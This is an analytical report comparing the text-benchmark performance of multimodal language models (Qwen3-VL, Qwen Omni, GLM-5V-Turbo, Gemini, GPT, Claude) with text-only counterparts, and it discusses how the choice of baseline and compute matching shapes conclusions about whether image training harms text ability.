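Alibaba published comparisons of its largest Qwen3-VL models with text-only Qwen3 models of the same size. Both families include Instruct models, which answer directly, and Thinking models, which first write out a long chain of reasoning. On AIME 2025, a maths contest, the multimodal Instruct model scored higher than the text-only one (74.7 against 70.3), but the multimodal Thinking model scored lower than its text-only equivalent (89.7 against 92.3). The multimodal Thinking model also scored lower on HMMT, another maths contest (77.4 against 83.9).

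Perhaps the Instruct model gained from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which the text-only Thinking model had already had in some form. But the gain did not extend to all maths, as the same Instruct model scored 5.1 points lower than its text-only relative on PolyMATH, a multilingual test. Overall, the multimodal Instruct model scored lower on 12 of 17 tests, and the multimodal Thinking model on 19 of 22 (the average in the table excludes one of the 22 because it uses a rating scale). Most of the losses were small, but they were too consistent to look like random variation around zero.

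The measured effect can depend more on the choice of text-only baseline than on training with images. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives two such baselines for a smaller Qwen3-VL Instruct model with 30 billion parameters. The multimodal model scored 69.3 on AIME 2025, 47.7 points above the original Qwen3 model and 8.0 above an updated version. Almost 40 points of the larger difference therefore reflect improvements Alibaba had already made to its text model.

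Alibaba describes Qwen3-Omni, which also handles sound, as on par with its text-only counterparts. The Instruct version scored 86.6 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, against 89.3 for the text-only model, and 69.6 on GPQA against 70.4. Publishing both scores lets readers judge whether a loss of 2.7 points counts as "on par" for their needs.

Z.ai compared GLM-5V-Turbo with its language-only base on programming and agent tasks. The multimodal model scored higher on server-side code (22.8 against 20.5) and on exploring code repositories (72.2 against 68.9). Z.ai writes that it also surpassed the base model on front-end code, but the published scores are 68.4 for the multimodal model and 69.4 for the base. On agent tasks, the multimodal model gained up to 6.7 points on ClawEval and lost 3.0 on ZClawBench.

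The comparison includes no tests of general knowledge or contest maths. *GLM-5V-Turbo* reports that abilities left out of reinforcement learning sometimes decline, especially those least like the trained tasks, so a test set that resembles the training tasks could miss such losses.

### What independent tests found

Outsiders can run the same comparison on downloadable models. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests the extracted language parts of several multimodal models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against related text models. These are not always the exact models that the multimodal ones were built on.

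General knowledge held up, with MMLU scores in the five main pairs changing by between −2.3 and +3.0 points. But every multimodal model did worse on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions about things like length or wording. InternVL3.5 lost 1.8 points, Qwen3-VL 5.4 and Qwen2.5-VL 9.6. A sixth model, Molmo2-O, lost 18.7. Some failures were simple. For example, a model asked to say "My answer is maybe" produced only "My answer".

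The three models compared with older Qwen text models also lost 12 to 14 points on GSM8K, while the two compared with Qwen3-8B lost about 2. The grading program has to find the final answer in the response, so some of these losses may come from worse formatting rather than worse maths. Formatting losses still matter to anyone whose software depends on an exact format.

To check whether any further training would lower text scores, Choi and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained further on text alone. Compared with the same original model, the text-only version did not change on IFEval and gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, while the multimodal version lost 9.6 points on IFEval and 14.3 on GSM8K. This suggests that multimodal training caused much of the loss. The comparison does not fully isolate its effect, however, because the attention weights that the researchers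 examined had typically changed about four times as much in the multimodal version. In a smaller experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters lost about five points on IFEval after fine-tuning on text alone, so some loss can occur without any images.

Test settings can turn a gain into a loss. Alibaba reports an IFEval score of 83.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL Instruct model, against 83.0 for Qwen3-8B. Choi and colleagues compared the same two models and found a loss of 5.4 points for Qwen3-VL. The results probably differ because the two teams prompted the models, sampled their answers and scored them differently.

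The size of the loss also seems to depend on the backbone. Language models often direct much of their attention to a token near the start of the text, and the researchers argue that image training can disrupt this pattern. Models in which the pattern was weaker before image training tended to lose more on IFEval, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across six pairs and 0.88 across a larger set of 17. Six pairs are too few to establish the explanation, and the backbones differ in many other ways. But a forecast based only on a model's size or its share of image data would miss this factor.

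### What range is plausible?

Based on these results, multimodal training plausibly changes the average text score of a recent open model by about −2 to +1 points if the developer tried to protect text ability. Larger average gains, such as those of NVLM-D and Kimi K2.5, came with a great deal of other training. The effect on individual skills varies much more. A model could realistically lose five to seven points in contest maths or programming, and small models can lose ten or more where answers must follow a strict format. Academic knowledge scores usually change by only a few points, so a developer that reported only MMLU-Pro could miss most of the harm.

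Better-controlled evidence suggests that the average effect can be close to zero. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* compares models trained on the same amount of text and reports that average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks stayed about level as the amount of multimodal data increased. Models trained with images also did better on written puzzles about mazes and maps, and this advantage grew with model size. However, the models were small, and the comparison covers only pretraining.

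These figures may not carry over to closed models. Most of the losses in the table come from late fusion, but Google used early fusion for its first Gemini models. Leading closed models are also probably larger than most of the models here, and the evidence on whether size protects text ability is mixed. Their developers can afford more and better text data, which could offset a loss, but they may also use more images, video and sound, which could increase it. The same Qwen2 backbone lost 6.3 points on average under one recipe and gained 4.3 under another, so an outsider who knew a closed model's size and starting point still could not confidently predict whether multimodal training would improve or reduce its text performance.

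## What have the developers of closed models said?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually describe a new model's text ability by comparing it with their earlier models. Those models were also trained on images, so the comparison doesn't show how multimodal training affects text performance. Google addressed this question more directly in 2023, but its evidence was that the first Gemini models had set records. Alibaba comes closer to an answer by publishing text scores for its Omni models, which handle sound as well as images, beside scores for closely related models, though these also accept images.

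Most of these statements come from technical reports, system cards and model cards, in which developers describe a model, its tests and its risks. A few come from the training-data summaries that companies publish for the European Union.

### Google's answer in 2023

In *Gemini*, Google calls it an open question whether joint training on text, images, sound and video can produce a model that is strong in each domain, even compared with systems built for only one. It answers, "We find this to be the case", and cites the models' record scores on tests in all four domains.

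For text, the largest model, Gemini Ultra, set records on 10 of 12 popular benchmarks. Some of the margins were narrow:

| Test | Gemini Ultra | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 90.0% | 86.4%, the previous record |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.4% | 92%, the previous best with the same prompting |
| American Mathematics Competitions, 2022–23 | 32% | 30%, GPT-4 |

The records show that Google's jointly trained model led the field on most of these text tests, but not how joint training affected its scores.

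Google's question is also easier to answer than the question of how multimodal training affects text performance. A model can be strong in every domain and still score a few points lower on text than it would have without multimodal training.

Other choices contributed to the scores. For MMLU, Google had the model write several chains of reasoning for each question, for example 8 or 32, and took the consensus answer if enough of them agreed. Gemini Ultra did best with this method, so part of its lead may come from the way Google asked the questions. Google also increased the share of "domain-relevant data" near the end of training, which could have raised text scores whether or not the model was also trained on images.

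Google fine-tuned Gemini Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses a sensible continuation of a text. Its score rose to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4. Google concluded that such results are sensitive to what the training data contain, and reported only a HellaSwag score obtained without the extra extracts. This sensitivity also makes it hard to tell whether training on images raised or lowered a text score.

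### Comparisons with earlier models

The main results table in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers six Gemini models from three generations, all of which take text, images, video and audio. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, text scores rose from 17.5% to 88.0% on the AIME 2025 maths contest and from 58.1% to 86.4% on GPQA Diamond.

Google lists many changes that could explain the 70-point gain in maths. It changed the architecture, added more varied computer code to the training data, improved its filtering and used more computation for reinforcement learning. It also trained the new models to reason at length before answering. Over the same period it significantly expanded its video training data. If the extra video lowered the maths score by a point or two, a gain that large would hide the drop.

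Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller Gemini 2.5 models by distillation, in which a small model is trained to copy a larger model's predictions. If multimodal training reduced the larger model's text ability, some of that loss could pass to Flash, even if Flash itself were trained without images.

A second table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from other companies. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, has no image input, so this is a comparison between a multimodal model and a text model:

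| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 54.0 | 27.8 | +26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 82.2 | 71.6 | +10.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 86.4 | 81.0 | +5.4 |
| FACTS Grounding (staying faithful to a document) | 87.8 | 82.4 | +5.4 |
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 88.0 | 87.5 | +0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.0 | 70.5 | −1.5 |

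The differences range from −1.5 to +26.2 points, a much wider spread than in the text effects that developers of open models have recently measured. Two companies built these models with different data, sizes and methods, which probably explain most of the gap. Google does not present the table as evidence about multimodal training.

*Gemini 2.5* also describes an experiment by Joel Zhang, an independent developer who set up Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The model had trouble reading the screen, so Zhang's software translated the necessary information into text. For part of the game, Zhang removed all images from the model's input, and it played about as well as before. This shows that the model did not need the images when the text already contained the information. But the model had still been trained on images, so the experiment does not measure how multimodal training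 affects text performance.

Google's more recent model cards are shorter and rely on earlier models. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it is giving more essential information than in previous cards and hopes details of the training data will help developers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes the Gemini 3 series as "natively multimodal". It presents the model as better at coding, knowledge work and multimodal tasks, and names Gemini 3.5 Flash as both its basis and its point of comparison.

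Google then built Gemini 3.7 Flash on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 card for how the company processed the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of these documents, the cards for versions 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 of Flash are dated between May 19 and September 2, 2026. A customer who follows these updates learns how each model improves on the last. But when one multimodal model builds on another, any effect that training on images had on the first can carry over to its successors without appearing in a comparison between them.

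OpenAI takes a similar approach. In the GPT-5 system card, it writes that the new system "outperforms previous models on benchmarks" and does better in writing, coding and health, which it describes as three of ChatGPT's most common uses. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also plots scores against another influence, reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before answering. It warns that the scores for older models come from recent versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the scores in earlier cards.

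OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its vision section measures how often the models respond safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally did better than Sol. OpenAI reports one "regression", on hateful content, which it says is not statistically significant. That result compares how safely two multimodal models respond to images, so it isn't evidence that image training reduced text ability.

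Anthropic also emphasises progress in its cards. It calls Claude Opus 5 "substantially stronger" than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and reports the largest gains in computer use, long pieces of knowledge work and agentic coding (programming tasks the model carries out on its own). For Claude Sonnet 5, it reports gains over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in professional tasks, coding, multimodal reasoning and agentic search. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compares their cybersecurity results with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

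Coding and multimodal reasoning improved together in Sonnet 5, but that doesn't show that image and text abilities no longer compete. Better data or more reinforcement learning could have raised both even if some competition remained.

Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are not its predecessors. On many tests it found Opus 5 comparable to them, and sometimes ahead. The comparison helps customers choose between models on sale, but it does not help isolate the effect of multimodal training on text performance, because image input does not distinguish these models from one another.

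xAI, which develops the Grok models, reports a different sort of result. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes its tests as covering three areas: the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies in the model's behaviour, and knowledge that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Such tests can inform a decision about whether to release a model. xAI did not design them to find a loss of a point or two in general text ability.

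### What developers say about the training data

OpenAI briefly explains what images, audio and video contribute to GPT-4o's training. It says that code and maths help the model develop "robust reasoning skills", while multimodal data teaches it to interpret and produce material other than text. OpenAI adds that the model learns "language patterns" and nuances of speech from the multimodal data. This might improve text performance, but OpenAI does not say how large any benefit is or whether it appears in text scores.

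The later descriptions are less specific. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both say that the company trained the model on "diverse datasets". According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic has not disclosed the architecture, number of parameters, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5.

More detail appears in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form for the European Union. OpenAI ticked the highest available range for every kind of data:

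| Kind of data | Amount used to train GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours |
| Video | More than 1 million hours |

The summary contains no test scores and does not mention how multimodal training affected text performance. It confirms that OpenAI used a great deal of multimodal data, but the ranges it gives are too wide to show what share of the training data was text. Liew and colleagues found in their experiments that this share made a large difference to how much text performance declined.

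The ranges are so wide that images could account for a small share of the training tokens or more than half. For a rough estimate, suppose each image became 256 tokens, as with the typical encoder that Dai and colleagues describe, and the model saw 10 trillion tokens of text. One billion images would add about 0.26 trillion tokens, or 2.5% of the combined text and image tokens. Fifty billion would add 12.8 trillion, or 56%. Both amounts fall within the range that OpenAI ticked.

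OpenAI says that transcripts, captions and metadata represented part of the audio and video in Astra's training data, so the model learned from some of the "audio" data as text. A text-only model trained for comparison could include those transcripts or leave them out, and the two versions might score differently. If OpenAI ever published the effect of multimodal training on Astra's text performance, readers would need to know which version it had used.

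OpenAI also says that Astra is not a modified or fine-tuned version of a prior model so, unlike many of the open models, it has no earlier released model that could serve as its text-only backbone. OpenAI might still have begun with text alone and added images later in the same project. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers the same question about dependence on earlier models with "Not applicable".

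### Qwen3.5-Omni and its "text-only counterpart"

Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni through an online service, as the developers of closed models do, but it has published more about the model's text performance. In *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the company describes the larger version, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, as "on par with its text-only counterpart". It gives scores for both models on 14 tests:

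| Test | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 62.0 | 57.0 | −5.0 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad maths) | 68.3 | 65.5 | −2.8 |
| BFCL-V4 (using software tools) | 66.1 | 63.3 | −2.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 85.9 | 83.9 | −2.0 |
| HMMT Nov 25 (contest maths) | 86.2 | 84.4 | −1.8 |
| TAU2Bench (customer service) | 82.7 | 81.0 | −1.7 |
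| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 67.1 | 65.6 | −1.5 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 67.4 | 66.4 | −1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.8 | 85.9 | −0.9 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 60.2 | 59.6 | −0.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 92.3 | 92.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 94.3 | 94.2 | −0.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 89.7 | 89.7 | 0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 51.1 | 52.6 | +1.5 |

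The Omni model scored lower on 12 of the 14 tests, and the average change was −1.4 points. Many of the individual losses are small enough to be chance, but it is hard to attribute so many losses to chance. If the models were equally good and each of the 13 unequal results were a coin toss, the probability of the Omni model scoring lower on at least 12 would be about 1 in 600. The tests overlap in what they measure, so the actual probability is somewhat higher.

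"On par" is therefore generous, but not absurd for a loss this small. Alibaba goes further in the introduction, saying the model keeps its text performance "without degradation" relative to Qwen models of the same size. The table doesn't support that, since the model lost 5.0 points on AA-LCR alone, although it lost only 0.6 on LongBench v2, which also uses long documents.

Alibaba does point out that the Omni model did slightly better at instruction following, which it credits to two parts of post-training. One taught the model to answer spoken questions as well as it answered the same questions in writing. The other used reinforcement learning to reward it for staying consistent over long conversations. This explanation is plausible, and neither part involves learning about text from pictures.

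A more basic problem is that Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct is not a text-only model. Alibaba must have trained it on images, because the company reports its scores on image and video tests in the same document, as a baseline for the Omni model's vision. Alibaba also says that the Omni model's vision encoder comes from Qwen3.5. By "text-only" the company may mean that the model replies only in writing, since the Omni models can also speak.

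The comparison therefore measures the effect of further training on a model that could already process images. The Omni model's language component started from the weights of Qwen3.5. Alibaba kept those weights frozen while it trained the encoders, then trained the whole model on about 4 trillion tokens. Alibaba reports that 46% of these tokens were audio, 22% images, 21% text and 10% video. If image training had already lowered Qwen3.5-Plus's score by two points, both models would probably score lower as a result, and the difference between them would not show it.

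Khandelwal and colleagues saw text loss become unstable in an 8.3-billion-parameter model with 20% text, but Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost only 1.4 points on average despite its low share of text. Alibaba's models are much larger, with hundreds of billions of parameters, and nearly half the data was audio, which did little harm to text in the experiments of Khandelwal and colleagues.

Post-training may also have reversed some loss of text ability. Alibaba trained separate specialist models for text tasks, vision and audio, then trained a single model on their answers. It says all the specialists started from the pretrained Qwen3.5 model. If the text specialists never went through the extra audio and image training, the Omni model could have relearned from them text skills it had partly lost. The published scores are only for the final model, so they don't show how large any such loss was before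 post-training.

Alibaba's table is even less informative about the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, because it compares Flash with the same Plus baseline and gives no scores for a Flash model without the Omni training. Flash scored lower than the baseline on all 14 tests, by 11.2 points on average and by as much as 27.2 on the HMMT maths contest. Alibaba notes elsewhere in the document that the two Omni models differ substantially in scale. Much of the gap is probably due to size, and these scores can't show how much, if any, comes from multimodal training.

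### Qwen3.8-Omni

Alibaba's next model allows a better comparison because both sides are Flash models. In *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the company says that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash keeps text abilities comparable to those of "similarly sized text-only models". The closest relative in its text table is Qwen3.8-Flash:

| Test | Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 58.7 | 57.8 | −0.9 |
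| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.7 | 91.0 | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software engineering) | 81.0 | 80.5 | −0.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 81.3 | 81.5 | +0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 35.9 | 36.5 | +0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 91.9 | 92.6 | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.5 | 63.3 | +0.8 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole code repositories) | 48.1 | 48.9 | +0.8 |
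| CoWorkBench (office work) | 73.9 | 75.3 | +1.4 |

"Comparable" is a fair summary here. The Omni model scored higher on six tests and lower on three, with an average change of +0.3. The largest gain was on CoWorkBench, which Alibaba developed itself. Without that test, the average would be +0.1.

For DeepSWE, Alibaba ran each model in two software set-ups and reported the better result, which tends to raise scores. It also corrected faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and retested its models on the corrected version. If it treated both models alike, neither choice should favour one much, but differences below one point could easily change with another set-up.

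Qwen3.8-Flash is not a text-only model either. Alibaba also reports its scores on image tests. On MathVision, which poses maths problems with pictures, it scored 90.6 and the Omni model scored 91.8. Of the models in the text table, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash is missing from the image table. The Omni model beat it on seven of the eight tests for which both have scores. But another company built DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a different recipe, so this result has the same weakness as Google's comparison with DeepSeek R1.

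A better data mixture may have contributed to the improvement over Qwen3.5-Omni. Text made up about 42% of the main multimodal stage, roughly double the earlier share, which fits the evidence that more text protects text ability. But Alibaba also changed the backbone, the attention mechanism and the post-training, and its account of pretraining includes no experiment that changed only the mixture.

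The tests also changed. The table for Qwen3.5-Omni included two long-document tests and two contest maths tests, but the newer text table has neither. Qwen3.5-Omni's largest loss was on long documents, and other multimodal models have lost several points in contest maths. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash may have avoided such losses, but the nine tests in its table don't cover either area.

Alibaba says that, in post-training, learning from specialists "reduces interference among modalities and task domains" compared with fine-tuning directly on mixed data. It thus treats competition between text and other media as a problem it still has to manage, even though the final scores show little sign of harm.

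The word "native" can mislead. Alibaba calls both Omni models natively multimodal, but it trained each one from the weights of an existing Qwen model. Google used the same word for the first Gemini models, which it trained on all media from the beginning. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether there was an earlier model to compare with, or whether that model had already learned from images.

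### How the statements compare

The developers' statements differ mainly in what they compare the model with. In 2023, Google presented record results as proof. Its later documents, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, report improvement over an earlier model. Alibaba claims that its model performs as well as a closely related model from the same generation. OpenAI's training summary does not mention text performance.

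In the table, "not separated" means that the comparison combines any effect of multimodal training with other differences between the models.

| Document | Date | Claim that bears on text ability | Baseline | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini* | 2023 | Joint training can give strong results in each domain | Previous records, rivals and Google's own PaLM 2 | Implied to be harmless |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o's data | 2024 | Multimodal data teach non-text skills and "language patterns" | None | Not measured |
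| *Gemini 2.5* | June 2025 | Large gains in maths, science and code | Earlier Gemini models and rivals | Not separated |
| GPT-5 system card, OpenAI | 2025 | Better than previous models on benchmarks | Earlier OpenAI models | Not separated |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash model card, Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Better coding and knowledge work | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not separated |
| Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic | 2026 | Clear gains in coding and professional tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not separated |
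| Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic | 2026 | Stronger across the board | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not separated |
| GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not separated |
| GPT-6 Astra training summary, OpenAI | September 2026 | None | None | Not mentioned |
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* | 2026 | On par with a "text-only counterpart" | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, which takes images | Partly measured: −1.4 on average |
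| *Qwen3.8-Omni* | 2026 | Comparable to text-only models of similar size | Qwen3.8-Flash, which takes images | Partly measured: +0.3 on average |

Alibaba has also used much the same wording for different results. It called Qwen3-Omni on par despite a loss of 2.7 points on one test, and later described the average loss of 1.4 points and the average gain of 0.3 in similar terms. A reader who saw only that wording could not tell a consistent small loss from no loss.

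Alibaba published the scores, so readers can see where its description is too favourable. A claim to have set a record or improved on last year's model doesn't show how multimodal training affected text performance. For example, Google's claim that Gemini Ultra beat the previous MMLU record would be true whether training on images had lowered the model's score by three points or raised it by three.

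## Why does a text score say little without a known baseline?

A new model can score higher on text than its predecessor even if multimodal training lowered its text ability, because developers change many other things between releases. Isolating the effect of multimodal training requires a baseline that differs from the new model only in that training. The two best candidates are a text-only model trained on the same text and one trained with the same total computation, but comparing the new model with each can lead to opposite conclusions about whether multimodal training helped or harmed text performance.

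### Splitting a score change into two parts

The change from an old model to a new one has two parts:

*new score − old score = text effect + everything else*

The effect of multimodal training on text performance is the new model's score minus the score of its text-only counterpart. The counterpart's score minus the old model's score is the combined effect of everything else, including any changes in text data, model size, compute, post-training and how the developer ran the test.

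Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model scored 80 and the new multimodal model scores 86. The 6-point gain is compatible with a positive text effect, a negative one or none:

| Score the text-only counterpart would get | Text effect | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | +2 | +4 |
| 86 | 0 | +6 |
| 88 | −2 | +8 |

The two published scores are the same in every row. Readers who learned that the developer had also doubled its text data still couldn't work out how multimodal training affected the score unless they knew how many points the extra data added.

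If the old model was also multimodal, its score already includes an effect from multimodal training. If that training lowered both models' scores by 3 points, their text-only counterparts would have scored 83 and 89, and the gain would still be 6 points. Comparing two multimodal models can show at most how the effect of multimodal training on text performance changed between them, and only if nothing else changed.

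### What each baseline can isolate

Developers and researchers use at least six kinds of baseline, listed here roughly from the least to the most informative about multimodal training:

| Baseline | What else differs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model | Almost everything | Which model scores higher |
| The predecessor | Data, size, computation, post-training | Progress since the last release |
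| A sibling of the same size and generation | Often post-training, sometimes the text data | A rough text effect, if the sibling is really text-only |
| The backbone | All training since the backbone, including new text | The effect of all the later training together |
| A text-only model with matched tokens | The multimodal model uses more computation | The effect of adding multimodal data to a fixed amount of text |
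| A text-only model with matched compute | The multimodal model sees less text | The effect of spending part of a fixed budget on multimodal data |

Google used a rival model, DeepSeek R1, as a baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its recent model cards use earlier Google models. Alibaba compares its Omni models with other models in the same family, while Dai and colleagues compared their models with the backbone models they were built on.

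A backbone is an imperfect baseline because, although it is the same model before multimodal training, it has also had less training of every kind. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, measured how much this matters in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. They took a text model with 1.7 billion parameters partway through its training, added vision in six different ways and continued training on 70% text and 30% image–text sequences. They also continued training the original model on text alone, using the same total computation.

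The six multimodal models averaged between 56.4% and 56.7% on 12 text benchmarks. The result looks different depending on which text model one subtracts:

| Text-only baseline | Its score | Text effect it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Finished soon after the point where vision came in | 56.5 | −0.1 to +0.2 |
| Continued on text for as long as the others | 57.3 | −0.9 to −0.6 |

Adding vision appears to cause no loss in text performance when the multimodal models are compared with the earlier text model, which plays the role of the backbone, but they scored a little under a point lower than the model that kept training on text. Training on extra text had improved the multimodal models, which offset the loss from adding vision. The differences are small and come from single training runs, but the same thing could happen on a larger scale when a developer adds trillions of tokens to a finished text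 model.

### Matched tokens or matched compute?

Suppose a developer trains a multimodal model on 100 billion tokens of text and 30 billion tokens of multimodal data. A text-only model with matched tokens trains on only the same 100 billion tokens of text, so it needs less computation. A text-only model with matched compute uses as much computation as the multimodal model, which is enough to train on about 130 billion tokens of text.

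*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* reports detailed enough results to make both comparisons with the same models. The researchers, at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, emphasise matched tokens and find average text accuracy broadly unchanged. But they also publish scores from partway through training. Since they kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, a model that has reached 250 billion tokens in total is a fair stand-in for one that stopped there. For the largest model, the averages over 16 text tests are:

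| Multimodal tokens per text token | After 250 billion text tokens | Change from text-only | After 250 billion tokens of all kinds | Change from text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.77 | | 44.77 | |
| 0.1 | 45.50 | +0.73 | 44.48 | −0.29 |
| 0.2 | 45.21 | +0.44 | 44.09 | −0.68 |
| 0.3 | 46.03 | +1.26 | 44.42 | −0.35 |

All three multimodal models beat the text-only model when trained on the same number of text tokens, but lose to it when trained on the same total number of tokens, which takes roughly the same compute.

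None of these differences is large enough to establish a real gain or loss. In the run with a ratio of 0.1, the average fell by 0.03 points over one stretch of 25 billion tokens and rose by 1.02 over the next, so a result can change by a point depending on when training stops. The declines in the last column are smaller than that. A developer with these results could still report either a small gain or a small loss with accurate scores.

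Brown and colleagues found that multimodal training lowered text scores more clearly at matched compute than at matched text. With the same amount of text, their multimodal models scored on average 0.1 points below the text-only model at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6 below at 4 billion. With the same total computation, the text-only model led by 0.5 to 3.9 points because it was trained on more text. They conclude that visual data hurts text performance mainly by displacing text data. *Beyond Language Modeling* likewise reports that adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely affected text prediction, which was slightly better on one collection and slightly worse on another.

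The cost at matched compute grew with the share of image–text data. Brown and colleagues trained four models of the same size with the same computation:

| Share of image–text sequences | Average text score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.1 | 36.2 |
| 10% | 49.3 | 36.3 |
| 30% | 48.0 | 31.7 |
| 50% | 47.7 | 31.4 |

Knowledge scores fell the most, with MMLU dropping almost 5 points between the first row and the last, while the score on science questions dropped only 0.6. That is plausible if the main harm comes from missing text, since a model trained on less text is exposed to fewer facts.

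Even this study did not hold everything else fixed. Each training sequence contained several documents. The text-only model could use only the current document to predict the next word, but on text sequences the multimodal models could also use earlier documents. It isn't clear which models this favoured, or whether it affected the scores.

The right baseline depends on what limits the developer. If the developer has already used all the good text it can find, images don't displace any, and the relevant baseline is a text-only model trained on the same amount of text. If computing power is the limit, images replace some text, and a text-only model trained with the same compute is more relevant. Customers also need this second baseline if they want to know whether a text specialist would have been better.

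### How much extra computation makes up for the images?

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* also connects the two baselines with a rule that estimates how much more computation a multimodal model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model.

Let *r* be the number of multimodal tokens per text token. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with ratio *r* therefore uses (1 + *r*) times as much computation in total as it spends on text. The researchers fit the text loss of the best model at each budget with one formula:

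*text loss = E + (K*ᵣ */ text compute)*^*β*

*E* and *β* are the same for every mixture, while *K*ᵣ depends on the ratio. A lower *K*ᵣ means a model reaches a given loss with less computation on text.

Now take a text-only model trained with compute *C*₀. Its loss is *E* + (*K*₀ / *C*₀)^*β*. A multimodal model has the same loss when the fractions in the brackets are equal:

*K*ᵣ */ text compute = K*₀ */ C*₀

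Solving this gives text compute = Γ · *C*₀, where Γ = *K*ᵣ / *K*₀. Including the multimodal data, the total is

*total compute = (1 + r) · Γ · C*₀

The fitted values of Γ give these requirements:

| Ratio *r* | Γ | (1 + *r*) · Γ | Extra total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 | 16.9% |

Γ is below 1, so the multimodal data replaced some text, but inefficiently. At a ratio of 0.3, training saves 10.1% of the text compute but uses 27.0% on multimodal data. Each unit of multimodal compute therefore replaces about 0.37 units of text compute, compared with 0.50 at a ratio of 0.1. These figures are close to the 0.438 that Liew and colleagues estimated for a token of caption data using a different method.

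A developer that keeps all its text and adds multimodal data on top increases its total compute by 10%, 20% or 30%. This is more than the rule requires to match the text-only model, so the text loss should end up slightly lower. The developer could correctly say either that multimodal training did no harm to text or that it raised the compute needed for a given level of text ability by up to 17%.

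The rule assumes that the developer can choose the best model size for each budget, so it doesn't guarantee that a model of fixed size will catch up. It also uses the same *E* and *β* for every mixture, which means the percentages cannot change with scale, and nobody has checked whether they stay constant in models of commercial size. Finally, the rule only concerns loss, and in the discarded first run of Apertus 1.5, text loss recovered but benchmark scores did not.

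### Removing only the pictures

An improvement in text ability could come from the pictures or from the captions and other text around them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, separated the two by training pairs of models on the same text, with the documents in the same order. One model in each pair also received the pictures, and the other received blank padding in their place.

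Training with pictures made almost no difference to performance on ordinary text. Across model sizes and amounts of training, removing the pictures changed the loss on text-only documents by between −0.095% and +0.128%, averaging −0.006%. Models trained with and without pictures also had similar average scores on 15 text benchmarks. In the largest model, pictures did help with some spatial problems described in words, most consistently navigation, finding locations and planning.

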